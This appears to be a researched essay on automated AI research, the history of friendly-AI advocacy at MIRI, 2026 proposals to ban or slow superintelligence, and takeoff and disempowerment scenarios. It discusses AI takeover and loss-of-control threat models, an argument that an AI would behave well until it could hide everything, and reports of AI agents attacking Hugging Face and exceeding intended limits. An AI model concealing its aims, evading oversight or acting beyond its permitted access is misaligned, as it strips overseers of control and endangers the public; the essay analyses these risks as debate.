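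The weak part of the analogy is how results are checked. A computer can quickly verify a formal proof, which then stays correct, but a new training method needs a trial run, and one that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble judging whether a result was any good. Patel is more convincing about parts of the work that can be scored quickly and definitively, such as making a program run faster on the same chips.

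Experiments might therefore be the bottleneck, as they are in many of the models. METR looked for bottlenecks and, according to the extracts in thezvi, saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. This is the most important finding for the loop, but it is also one of the least secure, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

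Some forecasters who had expected a much smaller speed-up changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies build it within a year. Both are reacting to a single company's results, and their new forecasts depend on the feedback loop strengthening, which nobody has yet observed.

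On 28 September, before METR finished its work, more than 20 researchers published a paper through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, arguing that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. Their central warning, as quoted by Stan, is that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

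They also expect benefits, such as medical cures arriving years early. The risks they name include AI outpacing society's ability to adapt, people losing control of AI systems, and weaker checks on power. They write that a single developer with expert-level AI could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

The list of names is some evidence, because Pachocki and Clark can see results that their companies don't publish, and a warning like this one invites regulation of their own employers. But the figures Stan reports from the paper, such as Anthropic's 80 per cent of code and 26 per cent of research, are mostly about the share of work AI does. Its most striking forecast, that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028, is also about the work AI does, and the paper calls the extrapolations behind that date tentative. Even if the date is right, the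 effect on the pace of research would depend on how long the experiments take and how many chips are left to run them.

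## How friendly AI advocacy grew and changed its aims

The Singularity Institute, which did more than any other organisation to promote friendly AI, has changed its aim twice. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI. It soon turned to making such an AI safe, worked on that for about twenty years, and now campaigns for governments to ban anyone from building it.

### Hurrying the singularity

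Technological optimists in the 1990s first used "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed that a singularity was coming. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky narrowed the word to people who want greater-than-human intelligence to exist and work to create it. Kurzweil later used it for anyone who understands the idea of a singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, whether or not they work to bring it about.

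Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because he expected it to prevent most deaths. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began as a teenager, he complained that 150,000 people died every day. He also assumed in those years that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it, which would mean that people only had to build one quickly. The institute opened with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its purpose was to speed up the development of AI.

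By June 2001, Yudkowsky no longer relied on that assumption. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he argued that evolution made people selfish, but a machine starts with neither selfishness nor kindness, so its designers have to supply its goals.

This left much of the aim unchanged. He still wanted superintelligence soon, and saw no good reason why an AI with the right goals shouldn't "race at maximum speed" towards it. He thought such an AI would probably make itself into a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. People could live as they liked, but the Sysop would step in if somebody tried to attack a neighbour or to create a mind in order to torture it. He said the AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether there should be a Sysop, based on its goals and the facts. People would do all their steering before the AI grew powerful. Afterwards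 they would depend on its goals and have little ability to overrule it.

### The 2001 case against slowing down

In his chapter on policy, Yudkowsky accepted that a badly programmed superintelligence could wipe humanity out, but he worried that frightened people would take a larger risk to avoid that danger. He imagined someone choosing between two plans. The first has a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent existential risk (a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) and a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the risk entirely. The second is certain to carry a 20 per cent existential risk. The first may feel better because it could avoid the risk entirely, but its total risk is 85.5 per cent, more than four times that of the second.

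His main argument against delay was that better computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. With weak computers, building an AI takes far more than human ability. That requirement falls as computers improve, until the best project of the day can meet it. Making an AI friendly takes understanding, which faster chips don't supply. In 2001, he thought, anyone brilliant enough to build an AI was probably brilliant enough to make it friendly. Every year of better chips would narrow this margin, and eventually people with no understanding of friendliness could build an AI. With a thousand times the power of a brain in one machine, or a million times across a network, somebody might create one by accident.

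Abundant computing power would also change how people built AI. Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take less than a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the system, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. But with enough computing power, a blind search through possible designs, such as simulated evolution, would work as well as deliberate engineering. Friendliness would be harder to achieve that way and would take most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would win. He guessed that humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. He therefore wanted friendly AI to arrive shortly after AI first became feasible.

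He also wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, by which he meant the ability to build things molecule by molecule. He argued that a friendly AI could help people deal with dangerous nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to protect them from AI.

He thought regulation would make matters worse because legislators would enforce whichever theory sounded most plausible to them. Every mandatory feature he had heard proposed involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He expected people who thought this way to see the best parts of his own design, such as an AI that could rewrite itself, as loopholes to close. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project understood friendliness even less well than the board did, and only if that benefit outweighed the trouble the board caused everyone else. He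 preferred to trust the process by which the smartest researchers end up with the most advanced projects.

Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. Yudkowsky compared enforcing it to legally requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who don't understand the idea can be made to write code that looks well organised, but it probably won't be. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court check whether programmers had complied.

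Yudkowsky was harshest about "relinquishment", the proposal by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy that people should give up certain technologies. Joy kept writing that "we" must do this, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, improving chips would bring it within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted to see people get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before they claimed to be able to halt progress in computing.

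A failed ban would also do harm, since it would stop academics from discussing friendliness, drive projects into hiding and give the lead to people who cared less about safety. He instead recommended "selective support", which means choosing a preferred technology and accelerating it. Each extra person who works on friendly AI helps a little from the first day, whereas supporters of a ban achieve nothing until they have enough political power.

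Much of this depends on the hope that the most capable researchers will also take friendliness most seriously. Yudkowsky gave no evidence that they will, and commercial competition gives leading projects a reason to neglect safety.

### The institute's view in 2010

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the institute's purpose quite differently, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They thought the first AI able to do AI research as well as people might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures.

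In 2010, advocates still preferred friendly AI to a ban, but their reason was milder than Yudkowsky's in 2001, when he called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". They argued that a restrictive global treaty would be "difficult to enforce" because powerful AI would bring enormous benefits and competitive advantages. This argument also depends on incentives, which can change. If governments came to believe that a superintelligence would kill their own citizens along with everyone else's, the competitive advantage would disappear.

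Yudkowsky and colleagues had also lost some of the earlier trust in leading projects. They warned of an arms race that might go to "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed", and listed international cooperation among the subjects worth studying. They saw AI as mainly a software problem that needed new insights, so they had less reason to fear that better chips alone would put it within everyone's reach. But they also worried that if the insights came late, cheap hardware would already be plentiful, and people could immediately run many fast copies of the first capable program.

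### The Singularity Summits and Karnofsky's critique

The institute was too small to do this research alone, so it put much of its effort into attracting other people. From 2006 to 2012 it held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first one as a coming-out party for transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke at it.

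The Summits made the singularity better known, but they didn't necessarily make audiences worry about the future of technology. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, spoke at that year's Summit and through it met Thiel, who became one of their first investors. A conference set up by an organisation for safe AI thus helped launch one of the companies now competing to build superintelligence, although Legg had long taken the danger seriously.

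In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism on LessWrong called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He didn't recommend donating to the institute. He thought an AI built to pursue a "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had worked hard on the theory, because a small error could be disastrous and nobody could test the theory safely beforehand. He thought it might be better to have no such project at all.

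Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. He suggested that people could build very powerful AI the same way, as software that calculates which action would best achieve some result, explains the calculation and leaves people to decide whether to act. He also wrote that the institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and that its staff seemed too confident of their own rationality.

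Yudkowsky replied that people could not check a superintelligent tool's advice the way a driver checks a route on a map. A plan to cure cancer might have a million steps with effects that nobody could follow, so the tool would have to judge which effects people would object to, and that requires solving much of the friendliness problem anyway. Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, accepted much of the criticism of its management and described what he was doing to improve it.

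The reply about tools is good, but the more practical difficulty has been that companies turn tools into agents. An assistant that carries out its own suggestions saves its owner more work than one that waits for approval, and the systems that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were agents. Karnofsky's other objection has also lasted, and the institute's own leaders now agree that an attempt to build a friendly superintelligence would probably end in disaster. Karnofsky meanwhile came to take the risk from AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he helped create, recommended about $2.1 million for the institute in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

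### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The next month it dropped the word "singularity" from its name after thirteen years and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It put most of its effort into mathematical research on AI systems that reason about themselves and their goals.

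Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then explained the dangers of superintelligence to readers who would never have gone to a Summit, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who both recommended it. Bostrom favoured what he called differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Yudkowsky's selective support had included only speeding up the protective ones. Bostrom also suspected that slower progress in computer hardware would be better for humanity because people would have longer to work out how to control AI. His views brought the idea of slowing down back into discussion among people who agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless it had the right goals.

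The term "friendly AI" went out of use at about the same time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was writing about "value alignment" by late 2014, and MIRI used "aligning" in the title of its research agenda that winter. Unlike "friendly", the new word didn't suggest a pleasant manner, and mainstream researchers found it easier to use. It also covered much more. Training a present-day chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests counts as alignment work, whereas friendly AI was always about a machine that might one day be far more intelligent than people. Companies could therefore employ alignment researchers and sell the results, and a company that reports progress on alignment may mean only that its current product behaves better.

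Many people who wanted to steer AI concluded that they had to work where it was being built. Concern about safety was one reason for founding OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman presented this as praise, though Yudkowsky probably did not welcome it. Selective support was meant to speed up work on friendliness relative to AI in general. It attracted talented people to the subject, but some of them became more interested in building AI than in making it friendly.

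### Why the institute turned to a halt

In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, companies were training ever more capable neural networks, and nobody could determine a network's goals by examining its inner workings. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its priorities in 2023. Its leaders thought it extremely unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. They now put policy and public communication first, and wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

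OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also changed the politics. Ordinary people and politicians now took AI seriously, and MIRI's leaders noticed that officials would discuss extinction. They still thought a halt would be difficult, but it no longer seemed hopeless compared with the technical work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit organisation, had called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, by airstrike if necessary.

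In the 2001 chapter, Yudkowsky hoped for a short period in which only brilliant researchers could build AI, by careful design. Today's developers instead use enormous amounts of computing to search for networks that perform well, without designing what happens inside them. As with simulated evolution, a developer can produce a capable system without understanding it, which is what he feared. By his account, friendliness is hardest to achieve under these conditions, and careless projects have the advantage.

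### The old arguments against the new book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that present methods grow an AI instead of designing it, that its real goals will differ from those its trainers intended, and that people will get no second try once it can overpower them. They want a treaty that puts the world's advanced AI chips under international monitoring, with nobody allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also forbid people to publish research on more efficient methods. In effect this is relinquishment, so they have to overcome the objections Yudkowsky raised against it in 2001.

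The claim that no "we" exists is still the hardest to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that countries have so far avoided nuclear war because their leaders understood that they would lose it too. But the history of nuclear weapons, the test case Yudkowsky chose in 2001, is only partly reassuring. Treaties and pressure have held the number of nuclear states to nine, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's argument even one country with a superintelligence would be too many. A better reason for hope is that a government gains power by building a bomb but gains nothing from a machine that kills its own people. This gives governments a reason to hold back only if they believe the machine would kill their people, and many of the governments concerned don't believe that.

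Yudkowsky's prediction about the basement hacker has so far been wrong for the most advanced systems. Training one takes a data centre with many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would find such a building much more easily than a program on somebody's home computer. This advantage may not last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI efficiency has recently roughly tripled each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two. Progress would surely be slower under a ban, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the calculation explains why the book proposes restricting research as well as hardware, even though research is much harder to restrict.

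The argument that delay doesn't make friendliness easier assumed that chips would keep improving during the delay. If the supply of chips also stopped growing, Yudkowsky's falling line would level off, and people working on friendliness could catch up. He didn't consider this seriously in 2001 because he thought nobody could stop progress in computing. This objection therefore depends on the last one. The 2001 argument still holds unless a treaty can control chips, in which case delay could help a great deal, provided that somebody uses the time well.

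A ban could also leave the field to the least careful developers. How much that matters depends on how much care reduces the risk. In 2001 Yudkowsky compared a desperate attempt at avoidance, with a total risk of 85.5 per cent, to going ahead at a risk of 20 per cent. If the risk of going ahead is 95 per cent and every other number stays the same, the desperate attempt becomes the better choice. In December 2026 WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. At that figure, if a failed ban would still bring a 90 per cent risk, a ban would need about a 72 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Yudkowsky is therefore about whether anyone can align a superintelligence with methods available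 soon, and people with the same politics could still end up on opposite sides.

The objection that law can't verify friendliness remains strong, but it is a weaker argument against a complete ban than against milder rules. Inspectors can enforce a limit on chips without judging an AI's goals, but they have to judge those goals to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. This is difficult because a model could behave well during the test for the wrong reasons.

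Yudkowsky's argument from nanotechnology is the weakest of the arguments today. He wanted AI to come first so that it could protect people from self-copying molecular machines, which seemed close at the time. Nobody has built such machines yet, so they are now less of a reason to build AI quickly.

He was also wrong about who would campaign for a ban. He expected its supporters to know little about AI and to imagine it as a resentful human, and wrote that a well-informed and emotionally mature anti-technology group "verges on fantasy". Some campaigners talk about AI as he predicted, but the best-known group asking for a halt is his own, and engineers at the leading companies have also called for one.

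### Calls to slow down or stop

The wider campaign has asked for several different things. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Both conditions could in principle be met one day, so the proposed ban amounts to a long pause.

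Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed something stricter in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, sets out a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. The government would also seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill's supporters included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

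The bill's definition is hard to apply. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains "or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A company's lawyers would argue that their model doesn't meet it because the model can't do some ordinary job, while a strict regulator could argue that models already on sale do. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a similar difficulty, that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable.

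In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Altman agreed and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Some lawmakers wanted more. Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026) reported demands for a ban on superintelligence and for laws that would make companies liable for harm. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord.

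The demands grew louder in November, after Anthropic's mathematician announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. It also reported that Sanders asked the incoming Democratic majority for both, along with a national halt to building data centres. People had marched in London the day before to protest the risk of human extinction from AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang hadn't offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do it. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China.

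### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei published a second part on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling a pause or stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are too great to give up. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave similar reasons in 2010. Amodei added that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

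Unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, he wants the law to slow the leading companies down. He proposes compulsory testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and government power to block the training or release of a model whose safety hasn't kept pace with its abilities. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared this delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

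A waiting period lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. If each model had to wait 60 days, a finite-time singularity would be impossible, because only about six generations would fit into a year. Models could still improve alarmingly fast, since six doublings make a 64-fold gain. Forethought allows roughly three months for training a model, so a two-week wait would add little, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would make each cycle at least two-thirds longer. Progress would slow by less than that, because older models could continue to help with research during the wait.

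A few hours after Amodei's proposal appeared, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. This position differs sharply from Yudkowsky's 2001 plan for friendly AI, which accepted that people would lose control and tried to make sure they would be glad of the result. Altman and Brockman treat the loss of control as a failure even if the AI is aligned.

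They would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't state where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law, while OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among companies.

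### The opposition

Some opponents think even these measures go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have power over it. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2001, when he warned that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" rarely works as a social process. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. This is a reasonable worry about licences and compulsory audits, which cost a small company proportionately more. It applies less to a complete ban, which would prevent the largest companies from building superintelligence too.

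Other critics doubt that the companies are slowing down at all. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training begins, so only the company can say whether training was delayed. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. The blogger accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Amodei has also acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Outsiders can't easily check such commitments, which is a good argument for the evaluators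 that Amodei wants the law to require.

The objection that American restraint would let China win is a modern version of the 2001 argument about countries that ignore a ban. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, answered that extinction threatens China too and that its leaders are also worried. Supporters of an agreement still have to explain how each country would check that the other was complying. Amodei thinks the American lead is at most six to twelve months in ordinary circumstances, so a long pause by the United States alone would probably use it up.

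Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger is the people who control present technology. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can build and leave surveillance and automated weapons untouched. But a pause on advanced AI would also affect those uses, so people who disagree about the singularity could still vote for the same law.

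On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, with Democrats in the majority. Trump still prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and he could veto any bill Congress passes.

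## Does the case for friendly AI need a singularity?

The argument for friendly AI combines claims about goals with claims about circumstances. The claims about goals are that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind, that its makers therefore have to give it good goals, and that a capable machine with almost any other goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both make it more likely to achieve that goal. The claims about circumstances are that takeoff will be fast, one machine will get far ahead of everything else, people will have no chance to correct a mistake, and the machine will be superintelligent. The claims about goals could be true without a singularity, though they might then matter much less.

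Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan that he had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings (Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). He thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. The only threshold he cared about was AI software that could strongly improve itself, so his case doesn't depend on Kurzweil's accelerating change. It is harder to say whether it depends on an intelligence explosion, partly because the speed of takeoff affects other circumstances. A slower takeoff, for example, gives rivals time to catch up and people time to notice mistakes.

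### If takeoff is slow

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which he expects to happen. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will misread the phrase as meaning that powerful AI is a long way off, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast".

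Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a machine before the machine itself, because the worse version is easier to build. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform economies and armies, so weaker systems would have made the world very strange by the time superintelligence arrived. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

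When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky accepted the first step and rejected the second. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology but nowhere near 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world. Christiano had already answered in the essay that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while engineers will aim for it at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this showed that AI might develop differently, but not that it would develop smoothly. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so that growth might stay at 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died.

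World output has not doubled in four years, so neither man's forecast has been tested. Yudkowsky's better argument is about concealment and doesn't depend on economic growth. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore completely change how the system behaves, and its earlier good behaviour would have falsely reassured people.

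In a slow takeoff, developers still need to give AI goals that stay good as it becomes more capable. Working out how to do this before anyone builds a capable system is less urgent, because researchers can try their ideas on weaker ones. But a slow takeoff isn't necessarily safer, because more companies and governments would have powerful AI before anyone built a superintelligence, and they would know how much they stood to gain by building one first.

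### If many systems compete

In Yudkowsky's 2001 plan, a single friendly AI could protect everyone. If many systems of similar ability compete instead, the others can resist one with bad goals, so getting the first machine exactly right becomes less urgent. Each system still needs acceptable goals, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even giving every system acceptable goals would not be enough.

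They first ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to obey. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position.

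People can lose control to AI without anyone planning it or any AI deceiving them. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision lose business to those that don't, and countries that keep people in charge of their economies or armies fall behind rivals that hand more over to AI. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

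People might be getting richer the whole time. Suppose humans control 90 per cent of an economy and AI systems control the rest. If the human part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI part by 20 per cent, then after twenty years people have 80 per cent more than they started with, but they control only about 30 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities.

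On this argument, "alignment" can be much narrower than "friendly AI". A system that does exactly what its owner intends will replace the owner's staff when told to. Friendly AI was supposed to benefit people in general, so it might refuse, or at least warn them. But companies would have little reason to buy a system that refused, and competition would favour obedient ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk from many agents with no single defining event. It therefore places much of the remedy outside the AI systems, in how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs.

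Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios hardly react. He complains that the feedback in them always makes the danger worse, whereas new technologies have usually met organised resistance as well as support. He also points out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise cause a major political conflict before AI takes over anything, a break he calls a "social singularity".

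The marches and bills of 2026 support him, since they show that people do react. However, most of those protests were about superintelligence and extinction. It is much harder to organise a march against thousands of sensible decisions to automate offices. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but argue that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. That argument is too hasty for countries, which can make agreements and pass laws, but more convincing for a single company acting alone.

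### If people can correct their mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get no second try. If people get several tries, developers can learn from failures as other engineers do, and finding a set of goals that will be right forever is less urgent. The 2001 plan then looks risky for a different reason, because it would have left people with little power to overrule the machine. Research on how to detect bad goals in an AI would still be useful, and there would be a greater need to keep AI open to correction.

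A chance to correct mistakes is valuable only if the mistakes are visible and reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and every realistic way to get it back. On this definition, handing a task to AI isn't a catastrophe in itself. An electricity company that lets AI run the grid can take control again if it has kept trained operators, but probably can't, at least not quickly, if it dismissed the last one ten years ago.

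Developers who get many attempts also take the risk many times. Suppose each new generation of AI has only a 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of avoiding one for 30 generations is about 55 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single 20 per cent risk. Developers would have to reduce the risk over time by learning from the failures they survived. If those failures were small and obvious while the fatal kind stayed hidden, they might learn very little about how to prevent a disaster.

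Gradual change causes a similar difficulty. There may be no particular day on which people discover they have lost control. People usually correct their institutions through elections, strikes and protests, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of them.

### If superintelligence never arrives

Without superintelligence, the most ambitious parts of friendly AI lose nearly all their urgency. Nobody needs to carry out Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which was to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, so that a machine could act on the answer everywhere. People still need to do the more ordinary work of specifying tasks properly, testing whether systems do what people intended, and limiting what those systems can access.

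AI agents caused real security breaches in 2026, though no intelligence explosion was under way. The breaches show that systems well short of superintelligence can act beyond the limits people meant to set, but they don't show that such systems would try to take over or could succeed.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction is much harder to defend without superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki think AI could contribute to a catastrophe through human misuse, careless organisations or competition, even if it had no superhuman ability or hostile intentions. But they insist that a serious disaster is not the same as extinction. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why every attempt to survive and recover would fail. A superintelligent enemy would be one explanation because, unlike a failed power grid, it could deliberately prevent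 recovery.

Yudkowsky accepts that the case for friendly AI depends on superintelligence. He told Horgan that if there is no superintelligence, his institute's work "comes to nothing", and its donors could have bought mosquito nets against malaria instead. He said the same would be true if methods for controlling weaker AI carried over well to superhuman AI, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be kind. He considered these possibilities improbable. He concedes a little too much, because research on unintended goals could still be useful for weaker systems. But he is right that this research would no longer be a matter of everyone's survival.

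### What aligned AI would leave undone

The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from the opposite position to Kulveit and colleagues. They take an intelligence explosion seriously but reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, on which either AI is misaligned and humanity loses everything, or it is aligned and solves all the other problems.

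Their main worry is that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in that time. These include how to deal with new weapons, who may claim resources in space, and whether AI systems that might be conscious should have rights. Even a seemingly fair rule could go badly wrong. If each copy of an AI had one vote, for instance, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections.

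MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it is sensible to leave some of these problems to an aligned superintelligence. For example, searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. But a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country before superintelligence existed, and could then control the superintelligence too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, since seizing power is easier for AI with willing human helpers than for AI alone.

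Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Both options yield the same amount on average, but the guarantee removes the risk of getting nothing. Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share, so the two would need to make such a bargain beforehand.

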